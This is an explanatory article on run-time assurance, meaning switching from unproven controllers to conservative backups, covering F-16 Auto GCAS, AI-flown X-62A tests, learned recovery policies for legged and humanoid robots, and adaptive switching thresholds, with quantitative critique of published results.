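The unproven controller in the laboratory systems was usually a neural network, but in an F-16 fighter it is the human pilot. Pilots are highly skilled, but there is no proof that they will fly safely, and they can faint in a tight turn. The conservative controller is an automatic pull-up, and the switching rule is part of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The US Air Force began using this software in late 2014 and has it on more than 600 F-16s. Few takeover systems have as long a service record. In 2023, AI agents using learned policies flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against human pilots.

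Auto GCAS is meant to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to DefenceTalk, the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. On its page *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that this was not enough because false alarms wear down trust, a disoriented pilot may misread a warning, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, cite research that puts a pilot's total incapacitation after losing consciousness at 28 seconds.

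### A pull-up at the last moment

Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation and looks up the ground ahead in a stored terrain map. Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the software then reduces the terrain to a two-dimensional profile of its highest points and constantly recalculates the aircraft's recovery path. As long as that path clears the profile, the aircraft is inside the recoverable set and the pilot keeps control. When the path is about to touch the profile, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe course.

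Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes one rescue by the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 ft while the instructor called on the radio for the student to recover. With impact less than four seconds away, the F-16 rolled upright, climbed and levelled off. The instructor learned only from the cockpit recording that the system had recovered the aircraft.

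The developers chose when the system would take over by measuring what pilots would tolerate. Lyons and colleagues describe how test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots rated their anxiety at that moment to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. From these flights, the developers learned the latest time before impact at which a pilot would still consider a takeover premature. The takeover has to fall within the *nuisance budget*, which is the time between that point and the last moment at which a full-strength pull-up would just clear the ground. Earlier designers had measured this in height above the ground, but time works better because one rule then suits different aircraft.

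The harder the pull-up, the longer the system can wait. Suppose an aircraft is diving at angle γ and constant speed v, and pulls n times the force of gravity. Ignoring the time it takes to roll level, it loses this much height before it stops descending:

height lost = (v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

In a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s, the aircraft descends 100 m every second. It loses about 134 m of altitude while leveling off at 5 g, but about 513 m at 2 g. A system limited to 2 g would therefore have to take over 3.8 s earlier, when many pilots would still be about to pull up themselves. The stronger pull-up avoids those unnecessary takeovers without causing the system to miss more of the necessary ones.

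Altunkaya and Ozkol turn the pilots' wishes into two conditions. At least one control must go to its permitted maximum, and the aircraft's closest approach to the ground must equal a chosen buffer. In simulation, their design recovered from 499 of 500 random dives. They credit this result to a formally proven safety constraint, so the one failure presumably involved something the proof did not cover.

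### Why interfering ranks above failing to rescue

Airman Magazine lists three requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and keep close formation without a takeover.
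3. *Prevent collisions.*

Preventing collisions ranks last among the system's priorities because the pilot can switch the system off. Suppose one design would prevent 98% of ground collisions but interferes so much that pilots leave it off half the time, while another would prevent only 90% but stays on. If pilots are as likely to need the system when it is off as when it is on, the first design prevents 49% of collisions and the second 90%.

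Aviation engineers call a takeover that is needless or comes too early a *nuisance activation*. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what made them trust or distrust Auto GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, its use of a pull-up like the one they had learned in training, and a pair of arrows on the display that move together as a takeover approaches.

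These interviews support the priority order, but they do not show how often pilots in ordinary squadrons switch the system off. Writing about light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) say in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* that operators often ignore or disable terrain warnings that go off too readily. They see the continuing crashes as a sign of this, but give no figures for how many operators ignore or disable the warnings.

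Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect it to save them will fly more aggressively, and that the arrows might encourage this by showing exactly how close they can go. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before, and the system loses some of its benefit if it changes how they fly.

Because the pilot can override Auto GCAS, its guarantee is also weaker than that of Neural Simplex, which holds for any learned policy. Auto GCAS protects a pilot who is unconscious, confused or distracted, but not one who overrides it to continue the dive.

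### Saves, and crashes a pull-up cannot prevent

In tests that ended in 2010, the Air Force Research Laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of thumb for failure-free tests, this supports a failure rate below about one in 560 under the conditions tested.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service, the highest published count. Its undated page still showed that figure in August 2026. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Altunkaya and Ozkol cite eight pilots and seven aircraft up to 2019. In about 2016, when the count stood at four, the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service, a forecast the system has already exceeded.

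It is hard to be sure that an aircraft would have crashed without the takeover. In one save that Lockheed Martin describes, the student woke during the pull-up and pulled harder. A count of saves also does not give a success rate without the hours flown and the number of ground collisions that happened with the system switched on. The Air Force had a working version of the system in the early 1990s but halted the programme, partly because of a study that listed accidents but also left out flying hours. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, added the hours and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

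The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a working F-16 hits the ground, but that figure does not cover broken aircraft. Republic World's *US F-16 Fighting Falcon Crashes In Michigan* reports that a Texas Air National Guard F-16 crashed in September 2026 after a suspected bird strike knocked out its engine. The pilot ejected and survived. Whether or not that aircraft had Auto GCAS, a pull-up could not have made up for the lost engine. The first installations also left out older F-16s because their analogue flight computers had no software to update.

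### Weighing prevented accidents against induced ones

A takeover system can also cause accidents. LeClair and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX as evidence that regulators must look at the accidents a safety system might cause as well as those it prevents. Their study, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published but has not adopted as policy, is a plan for certifying Auto GCAS on light aircraft. It borrows a measure called the *risk ratio* from systems that prevent mid-air collisions:

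risk ratio = collisions with the system / collisions without it

(One sentence in the study inverts the fraction, but the formula is correct.) A ratio near zero means the system prevents nearly all collisions, a ratio of one means it makes no difference, and a ratio above one means it makes flying more dangerous. The numerator has three parts: collisions the system was never designed to prevent, *unresolved* collisions, which it tries and fails to prevent, and *induced* collisions, which it causes by taking over an aircraft that was in no danger.

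Suppose there would be 100 collisions without a system. One design leaves ten it was not built to prevent and five unresolved ones. Another leaves the same ten, resolves everything else and induces five. Both have a risk ratio of 0.15, but LeClair and colleagues would not treat them as equal. The five victims of the first design were about to crash anyway, while the five victims of the second would have landed safely. They therefore set a much stricter limit on induced risk:

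| Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation, cruising at least 1,000 ft above mountains | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Nuisance activation, flying continuously low over mountains | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Takeover that fails to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Erroneous takeover that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| Erroneous takeover that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

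In some places, the study states the limit for failed rescues per flight hour. That cannot be right, because a system that never rescued anyone would easily meet a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours. Light aircraft and other general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent 26.2% of fatal accidents. That is about one preventable accident in 390,000 hours, so a system that never rescued anyone would fail only that often.

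The limit makes more sense when applied to each takeover, and LeClair and colleagues argue for it that way elsewhere. They compare the system with an average pilot who has the same few seconds left. If such a pilot would hit the ground once in 1,000 times, the system should do so less often.

The limit on induced risk, one erroneous takeover in 100,000 hours, is about four times the rate of preventable fatal accidents in the same accident figures. If more than roughly a quarter of those takeovers ended in a fatal crash, the system would kill more people than it saved while staying within the limit. Safety therefore depends on the pilot's response, and LeClair and colleagues expect alerts and a disconnect switch to prevent such crashes. They think a pilot would very probably respond correctly in clear daylight, but in cloud the pilot would first have to check the instruments to tell whether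 the takeover was a mistake.

### A version for light aircraft, and the run-time assurance standard

NASA has adapted the F-16's approach to smaller aircraft. Civilian autopilots pull up more gently, generally below 2 g, and NASA's software partly makes up for this by choosing between a straight climb and a climbing turn to the left or right. Hook and colleagues simulated a Cessna 172 in more than 60,000 random situations, and the system protected the aircraft in 98.45% of them. Many of the failures happened close to stalling speed over very mountainous ground. The failure rate of 1.55% is about 15 times the limit of one in 1,000, if that limit applies per takeover.

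To measure needless takeovers, they replayed more than 8,000 recorded Cessna flights near Van Nuys airport in California, totalling over 3,000 hours, and checked whether the system would have intervened. It would have done so needlessly at least once in 34.05% of flights, or about 0.9 such flights per hour flown, far above either limit for nuisance activations. Most of these takeovers would have happened near airports, often while pilots were practising landings or simulated emergencies. LeClair and colleagues had found few nuisances in 61 hours of test flying with an earlier version of the software, but a short test programme may include little of this everyday training.

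The aircraft had flown without the system, so the recordings show what the pilots did after the point where it would have taken over. In the simulations, most takeovers left the aircraft well above the ground, so the system could probably wait longer without losing much protection.

Another remedy, which LeClair and colleagues recommend, is to suppress takeovers near runways, because an erroneous takeover is most dangerous close to the ground. However, this blocks necessary takeovers as well as unnecessary ones. The same problem arises when engineers suppress automatic braking in a robotaxi.

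NASA built the software to follow F3269, ASTM International's aviation standard for run-time assurance (LeClair and colleagues cite the 2021 edition). The standard covers aircraft systems that contain complex functions, but following it is not enough to get a system approved. No complete route to certification existed for Auto GCAS on light aircraft when LeClair and colleagues wrote, so they assembled one from existing rules for autopilots, terrain warnings and mid-air collision avoidance.

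Their plan also limits the harm from a fault in the conservative controller. The autopilot stays independent of Auto GCAS and limits every command it receives to normal rates of movement. A single fault can still send the aircraft in the wrong direction, but it cannot drive the controls to their limits.

LeClair and colleagues restrict their relaxed limits to systems that act when a crash is already likely, and state that the limits do not generally apply to automated or autonomous systems. A learned policy that flies the whole trip starts from a safe situation, so the argument that the victims were about to crash anyway does not hold.

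### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A puts a learned policy in the pilot's role. The Air Force Test Pilot School operates the aircraft, and its dogfights were part of a programme by the military research agency DARPA (Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency). *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the agents learned by reinforcement learning over "billions" of simulations, in which they consistently beat human pilots. The simulated contests had no rules against overloading the airframe, and the team added those limits before live flights. The win rate in simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well the agents fight within the limits of a real aircraft.

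In the air, the agents flew against ordinary F-16s with human pilots, starting with defensive manoeuvres and building up to head-on engagements. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in all and writes that the safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that the pilots did not have to take control during the dogfights, but it places the 21 flights before them.

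This record is encouraging about the agents but does little to test the takeover. If no takeover happened on any of the 21 flights, the rule of thumb supports only the claim that fewer than about one flight in seven would need one. Even that assumes the flights tested the same controller, but the team switched between agents and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights. Flights without a takeover also don't show whether a safety pilot would have acted in time. Kohler writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in 1.1 s on a collision course. For dives towards the ground, LeClair and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among Air Force flight testers that anything below 1.5 s requires a trusted automatic recovery system.

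The effect of the safety limits on average performance is also unknown, because the dogfight results are classified. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A while the AI pursued another jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The ride showed the Air Force's confidence in the aircraft but added little evidence about rare failures.

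### Automatic limits on the X-62A

In September 2024 the X-62A tested an automatic safeguard called Guardrails, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, present as run-time assurance for human and AI pilots. They object that a full switch to a backup manoeuvre is disruptive and keeps an aircraft from working near its limits. Guardrails instead blends the pilot's command with that of a backup controller, which makes a level 180-degree turn. The software simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates h, a measure of how much room would remain at the tightest point. The command is then:

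command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The designers choose β, which sets how early the backup begins to act. With β = 1, the backup has 5% of the weight at h = 3, 37% at h = 1 and all of it at h = 0, the edge of the safe region. The pilot's command has no weight there, so it cannot cancel the backup's, and the proof of safety depends on this.

In the tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 ft and then descend below 18,700 ft, and the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. In another, the limit was 4 g and the pilot commanded much more. Guardrails only capped the command, because in its model of the aircraft the force lags behind the command and never overshoots it. The real aircraft exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes,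 and the overshoot was harmless, but a limit that must never be exceeded would need a margin for it.

The X-62A flew with AI agents again in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had typically used simulated sensor data. Real data is noisier, so the flights were a useful test of distribution shift. The test flights still carry a safety pilot, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. A second series that month included tests of safety rules that keep an AI agent within limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

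In July, DARPA (2026) announced that AI agents had also begun to fly converted standard F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot on board monitors the agent and uses a switch to change between human and AI control, so a takeover still depends on a person noticing the danger in time.

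## A running robot dog that switches to a recovery policy

A pilot on board can supervise an F-16 flown by AI, but a robot running down a corridor at 3.1 m/s covers a metre in a third of a second, too fast for a person with a remote control to step in. A legged robot is also hard to model, because its feet strike the ground and slip, so engineers seldom have a verified feedback law to fall back on. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, therefore trained both controllers and the switching signal. One learned policy normally controls the robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1 weighing about 12 kg. A second learned policy acts as the conservative controller, and a neural network's estimate of the danger determines which policy is used. Earlier four-legged robots that avoided obstacles had mostly stayed below 1 m/s. Later systems have improved on the result, but few papers report as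 fully how much performance is lost by switching.

### The reach-avoid value

The first policy, called the *agile policy*, sets target positions for the robot's 12 joints. Its training rewarded running fast and reaching a goal within seven to nine seconds, and penalised collisions, so it avoids many obstacles by itself. Its information about the surroundings consists of 11 distances along rays ahead of the robot, which another network computes from camera images.

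The switching signal is the *reach-avoid value*, a number that is negative if the agile policy would reach the goal without hitting anything first, and positive if it would not. Two simpler functions of the current state s define it. The first, l(s), is zero or less within 0.5 m of the goal and positive elsewhere. The second, ζ(s), is positive during a collision and negative otherwise. Then

V(s) = max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(s′)}}

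where s′ is the state one step later if the agile policy stays in control. The minimum picks the better of two prospects, being at the goal now or getting there later, and the maximum makes the value positive if a collision comes first.

For example, in He and colleagues' formula, l is 0.8 at 1.5 m from the goal, 0.6 at 1 m and −0.6 at 0.25 m. Let ζ be −1 normally and +1 in a collision. If the robot passes through those three distances safely, the last state has the value −0.6, and the equation carries that value back to the other two. If the robot hits a box at 1 m, the value there is 1, and at 1.5 m it is 0.8. If it stops at 1 m until time runs out, the value is 0.6 at both distances, so getting stuck also counts as a failure.

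He and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy. They used a slightly discounted version of the equation so that repeated updates would converge. They also marked the last ten steps before each collision as increasingly dangerous, instead of marking only the impact. The complete system collided in 5.7% of simulated runs with this labeling and 14.7% without it.

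### How the same network steers the recovery policy

The recovery policy takes over when the estimated value reaches −0.05. The exact boundary would be zero, and the 0.05 is a margin for errors in the estimate. The agile policy resumes control as soon as the value drops back below −0.05.

The recovery policy receives no information about obstacles. It follows a *twist command*, which specifies a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and the robot may drop onto its knees to brake harder. The software uses the value network to choose the command. The network's inputs include the robot's current velocity, so the software can replace that with a candidate velocity and calculate whether the agile policy would be safe at that velocity. It searches for the candidate that brings the robot closest to the goal over the next 0.05 s while keeping the value below −0.05. It uses the network's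 gradient to adjust the candidate, and five adjustments are enough.

This gives the recovery policy a better option than stopping the robot. The search assumes that the robot can match the new velocity almost at once, but a robot running at 3 m/s needs time and space to slow down.

### Most avoided collisions became timeouts

He and colleagues tested the system in simulation with eight obstacles in a 5.5 m by 4 m area, much more crowded than most of the training. They trained each version three times from different random seeds and tested it on 10,000 random runs. Each run ended in success, a collision or a timeout. The "slower" policy in the table had half the usual reward for speed, and the "penalised" policy is explained below.

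| | Success | Collision | Timeout | Mean speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with switching | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Slower policy alone | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| Slower policy with switching | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 m/s |
| Penalised policy alone | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Penalised policy with switching | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

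For the standard agile policy, switching removed 16.0 collisions per 100 runs and added 14.2 timeouts and 1.8 successes. On net, about 89% of the avoided collisions became timeouts, in which the robot stayed safe but did not arrive in time. The gain in successes is smaller than the variation between training seeds (about four points), so it may not be real. He and colleagues say the system fails easily where dense obstacles form a dead end, because it has no memory or map to help it get out.

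Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what each outcome costs. Let S be the value of a success, C the cost of a collision and T the cost of a timeout. Leaving speed aside, switching changes the average result per run by

0.018 S + 0.160 C − 0.142 T

This is negative only if T is greater than about 1.13 C + 0.13 S, so a timeout would have to be worse than a collision. That would be unusual for a robot working among people. It could be true of a rescue robot that can survive a bump but must not arrive late.

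Switching looks less favourable when compared with simply using a slower robot. The slower policy alone ran at almost the same speed as the agile policy with switching. Per 100 runs, it had 9.8 more collisions, but also 13.9 fewer timeouts and 4.1 more successes. Switching is therefore better only if the penalty for a timeout is less than about 0.71 C − 0.29 S, where C is the penalty for a collision and S is the value of a success. If C is ten times S, the limit is 6.8 S, so switching is still clearly better when the penalty for a timeout is small. If C is only 1.5 times S, the limit falls to 0.77 S.

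### A single policy with a safety penalty

He and colleagues also trained a single policy to do both jobs. They used PPO-Lagrangian, a form of reinforcement learning that raises the penalty for collisions when there are too many and lowers it when there are few. This policy was slower than the switching system (1.41 m/s against 2.08 m/s) and still collided more often (9.1% against 5.7%). Its timeout rate averaged 13.5% but varied widely between training seeds, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

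Adding the value network and the recovery policy to this penalised policy cut its collisions to 2.8%, but timeouts nearly doubled. (He and colleagues do not list timeouts for this version, so they are calculated here as the runs that were neither successes nor collisions.) Each avoided collision came with about two extra timeouts, compared with 0.9 for the agile policy. The ratio is rough because there were only three seeds, but it makes sense that an override would interrupt more harmless runs per avoided collision when the underlying policy is already careful.

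He and colleagues also varied the threshold from −0.001 to −0.1. Collisions stayed between 4.3% and 5.8%, successes between 75.8% and 79.1%, and mean speed between 2.05 and 2.08 m/s. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the estimate runs from −1 to 1, so the sweep covered only a twentieth of the scale. It doesn't show how much performance would drop if the recovery policy took over much earlier.

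### Trials on the real robot, and a heavier load

On the real Go1, He and colleagues ran the system in a dim corridor, a furnished hall and an outdoor playground. It succeeded in at least nine of ten runs in each place. The agile policy alone was faster but collided more, and the penalised policy was slower and less safe than the switching system. The one collision in the corridor happened because the vision network missed an object in the poor light, so the value network had no information about the danger. Ten runs per place is a small test, since a robot that collided in 21.7% of runs would still complete ten in a row without a collision about 9% of the time.

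He and colleagues also showed the robot running on snow and carrying 12 kg, but a demonstration does not give a failure rate. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, varied the payload and floor friction in simulation well beyond the original training range. Under these conditions, *Agile But Safe* collided in 14.84% of runs and reached the goal in only 63.83%. The value network cannot detect this distribution shift because its inputs include neither payload nor friction.

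Their system, BAS, estimates the payload, the centre of mass and the friction from the robot's recent movements, and passes the estimates to the agile policy and the value network. The takeover then comes earlier when the robot carries a heavy load. BAS collided in 1.11% of simulated runs and reached the goal in 93.84%. On a real Go1, it completed 26 of 32 trials, while *Agile But Safe* completed 11. With a 5 kg load the score was seven out of eight against one, and on a floor made slippery with soap it was six against none. (Zhong and colleagues describe the real-world collision rate as 2.36 times lower, but that number is the ratio of the two success rates. The failure rate fell by a factor of 3.5.)

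Zhong and colleagues first trained the estimator on movements of the agile policy, but once the robot could switch policies, its recent movements came partly from the recovery policy. Retraining the estimator with switching turned on reduced collisions from 3.10% to 1.11%. The estimator is also a new point of failure. When they replaced its output with random numbers, the robot collided in every run.

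Moving obstacles are another gap, because He and colleagues trained their value network only on stationary ones. They warn that the robot may be hit by anything that moves faster than it can under the recovery policy. *DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this on a small wheeled robot by adding the predicted paths of pedestrians, and the uncertainty in those paths, to the map that all the networks use. Its recovery policy takes over at a risk score of 0.634 and keeps control until the score falls to 0.317. The next table shows, in percentage points, what outcomes replaced the collisions that switching prevented in simulation.

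| | Fewer collisions | More timeouts | More successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running quadruped, 2024 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| Quadruped with load and friction estimates, 2025 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Wheeled robot among pedestrians, 2026 | 12.3 | 4.4 | 7.8 |

One possible reason for the wheeled robot's better trade-off between collisions and timeouts is that Feng and colleagues rewarded its recovery policy when the whole run succeeded and penalised it when a hand-back led to a collision or timeout, while He and colleagues trained the robot dog's recovery policy only to follow commands. But the robots and tests also differ, and the wheeled robot's figures come from just 90 runs and a top speed of 0.22 m/s. In 24 runs on the real wheeled robot, switching cut collisions from five to one and produced three timeouts, though the robot still reached the goal after the time limit in all three.

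*Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion* (2026) reverses the usual roles by having the more athletic policy take over from the cautious one. The robot cruises at 0.2 m/s, and the second policy dodges an object that will arrive in 0.75 s. The robot dodged the object and returned to cruising in 29 of 40 trials.

### Adjusting the threshold from observed errors

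The proofs for earlier systems depended on a recoverable set, which *Agile But Safe* lacks. Its value network predicts whether the agile policy will fail, but not whether the recovery policy can still prevent the failure. The network and the recovery policy are also both learned, so either can be wrong, and safety isn't guaranteed.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had raised this objection two years earlier in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, pointing out that a neural risk estimate carries no guarantee in states outside its training data. They instead used an approximate physical model of the robot, and returned control to the learned policy only when the model predicted no further takeover for a set number of steps. In simulation, robots learning four skills, including balancing on two legs, had 48.6% fewer falls on average with this method than with the methods they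 compared it with. A real robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. These experiments tested safe training, at much lower speeds than in *Agile But Safe*. An approximate model might be as unreliable as a network when a robot runs fast over unknown ground.

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) keep the learned estimate but do not rely on a fixed threshold. Their method, ACoFi, checks each estimate a moment later. Before each step, the network predicts how safe the proposed action is, with higher numbers meaning safer. After the step, the software calculates an updated value from the robot's new observation. If the prediction was higher than the updated value, the difference is a *shortfall*, which measures how much the network overestimated safety.

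ACoFi stores the shortfalls and sets an allowance, q, large enough to cover most of them. The learned policy acts only if its predicted safety exceeds the usual threshold by at least q, apart from a small correction for discounting. A working error rate αₜ controls how much q covers. If αₜ is 0.2, q covers 80% of past shortfalls. After every step,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where α is the error rate the designer will accept, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the latest shortfall was larger than q and 0 otherwise. Huriot and colleagues used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 in their first experiment. An error then lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the switching rule stricter, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. Four good steps cancel one error, so the rate settles at one error in five. If errors keep coming, αₜ falls so low that q becomes infinite, and the backup takes over whatever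 the network predicts.

Under the theorem, errors occur in at most a fraction α of steps in the long run, even if conditions change. With a starting value of 0.2, the error rate over the first 1,000 steps can exceed 20% by at most 1.7 percentage points. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits only the share of steps with errors, so the errors could all come together at the worst moment. It also concerns the network's own safety values, which may be wrong about real collisions, and it does not certify the backup policy.

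The tests used two simulated cars. The first had to steer around two obstacles, sometimes with random disturbances to its speed and steering that were absent from training. With both disturbances, the safety value dropped too low in 3.4 of about 600 steps under a fixed threshold and in 2.4 under ACoFi. Without disturbances, it did so in 1.2 steps under the fixed threshold and none under ACoFi. ACoFi used the backup more than the fixed threshold did, for 22 steps rather than 10 in the undisturbed case, but the car still reached every goal.

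The second car had to navigate by camera among fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value is too low.

| | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

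Adapting the threshold cut unsafe steps by three quarters at α = 0.2 without reducing the number of goals. Switching at all, however, reduced the number of goals the car reached by about four fifths. The experiment again uses the network's own output to classify steps as unsafe, so it shows that ACoFi keeps the learned value high but not how many real collisions it prevents. Huriot and colleagues have not tried ACoFi on a legged robot.

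### Humanoids, where the backup may also fail

A four-legged robot usually stays on its feet when it stops, but a humanoid may fall over, so recent work also estimates whether the backup will succeed. This brings the switching signal closer to a recoverable set. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to predict whether a Unitree G1 could stop safely at each moment while it picked up an object, carried it and put it down. In simulation, they started the stopping routine from many points in the task and recorded whether the robot fell or hit something.

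Here the choice of threshold greatly affected how often the network missed dangerous states and raised false alarms. At one end of the range tested, it missed 0.6% of the states from which stopping would fail, but raised a false alarm in 38% of the safe ones. At the other end, it missed 18.5% and raised a false alarm in 1.1%. At the middle setting, both rates were about 6%. With more friction than in training, the share of dangerous states the network caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because feet that would have slid a little now gripped and tipped the robot over.

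Sun and colleagues argue that catching over 99% of dangerous states meets SIL 2, an industrial safety level. The network reached that rate in simulation, at its most cautious setting. On recordings from the real robot, it caught 94.1% of dangerous states and raised a false alarm in 30% of safe ones.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) applies the reach-avoid equation to the stopping policy itself, with standing still as the goal and falling as the failure. A second network estimates the probability of a successful stop. The robot tries to stop only if both networks have accepted the stop for five control steps in a row. Otherwise it goes limp in a controlled way and falls. In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. Under conditions like those in training,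 the combined test accepted 31 of the 797 stops that failed (3.89%) and rejected 9.7% of the stops that would have worked. On the human movements, which differed from the training data, a combined test accepted 18.5% of the stops that failed.

They also made 150 attempts to stop a real G1 at risky moments in five movements. The robot failed in 28 of 30 attempts during the movement with the highest predicted danger, and in one to three of 30 during each of the three movements with the lowest. For the remaining movement, they give the failure rate as both 1 in 30 and 50%. These results are weaker evidence for the estimate than they look, because they had not recorded the robot's posture and used the networks' own output to work out which attempts had failed.

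If a backup can fail, a designer may want more than one. *SafeFall* (2025) lets a protective policy take over once a fall is unavoidable. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) add an intermediate option for humanoids doing somersaults, which is to give up the flip but land on the feet. One network predicts whether the flip can continue, and another predicts whether the landing would work. The robot falls protectively only if both predict failure. Ju and colleagues set the first network's threshold so that the system would interrupt at most 1% of flips that were going well.

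In simulated front flips with strong disturbances, the robot's head hit the ground in 1.6% of flips, down from 27.7%, while the success rate fell only from 62.1% to 59.6%. With a lower threshold, the head hit the ground in about 4.6% of flips, with no measurable drop in the success rate. Single networks trained to do everything did worse, as in *Agile But Safe*. Even with the network that best protected the head, the head hit the ground in 10.1% of flips, and the robot completed 56.3%. On a real humanoid, the policy that the system chose succeeded at its task in 15 of 18 trials.

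The second threshold had a bigger drawback. When Ju and colleagues always used the landing policy after a takeover, the robot fell in 7.4% of flips and hit its head in 5.0%. The full system often classified a landing as too risky and let the robot fall instead, which raised falls to 26.1% and reduced head contacts to 1.6%. That is between five and six extra falls for each head contact avoided, which is worthwhile only if a protected fall does little damage.

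## Video streaming: falling back when conditions look unfamiliar

The robot dog's value network could not detect a heavy load, because its inputs did not include the payload. Another approach is to check whether current conditions resemble the training data and switch controllers when they do not. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on video streaming, where the worst outcome is a frozen picture.

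A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of about four seconds and stores each chunk at several qualities. Before each download, the player chooses a *bitrate*, the amount of data per second of video. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture. But if the network slows down, the player may use up its *buffer*, the video it has already downloaded, and playback then freezes until the next chunk arrives. The reward for a session is

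reward = Σ Rₙ − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, Tₙ is the time playback froze while it downloaded, and μ is the penalty for each second of freezing. The last term penalises jumps in quality. Suppose μ is 4 and bitrates are in megabits per second. Four chunks at a steady 2 score 8. Four chunks at 4 with a three-second freeze score 16 − 12 = 4, and four chunks that alternate between 4 and 1 score only 10 − 9 = 1.

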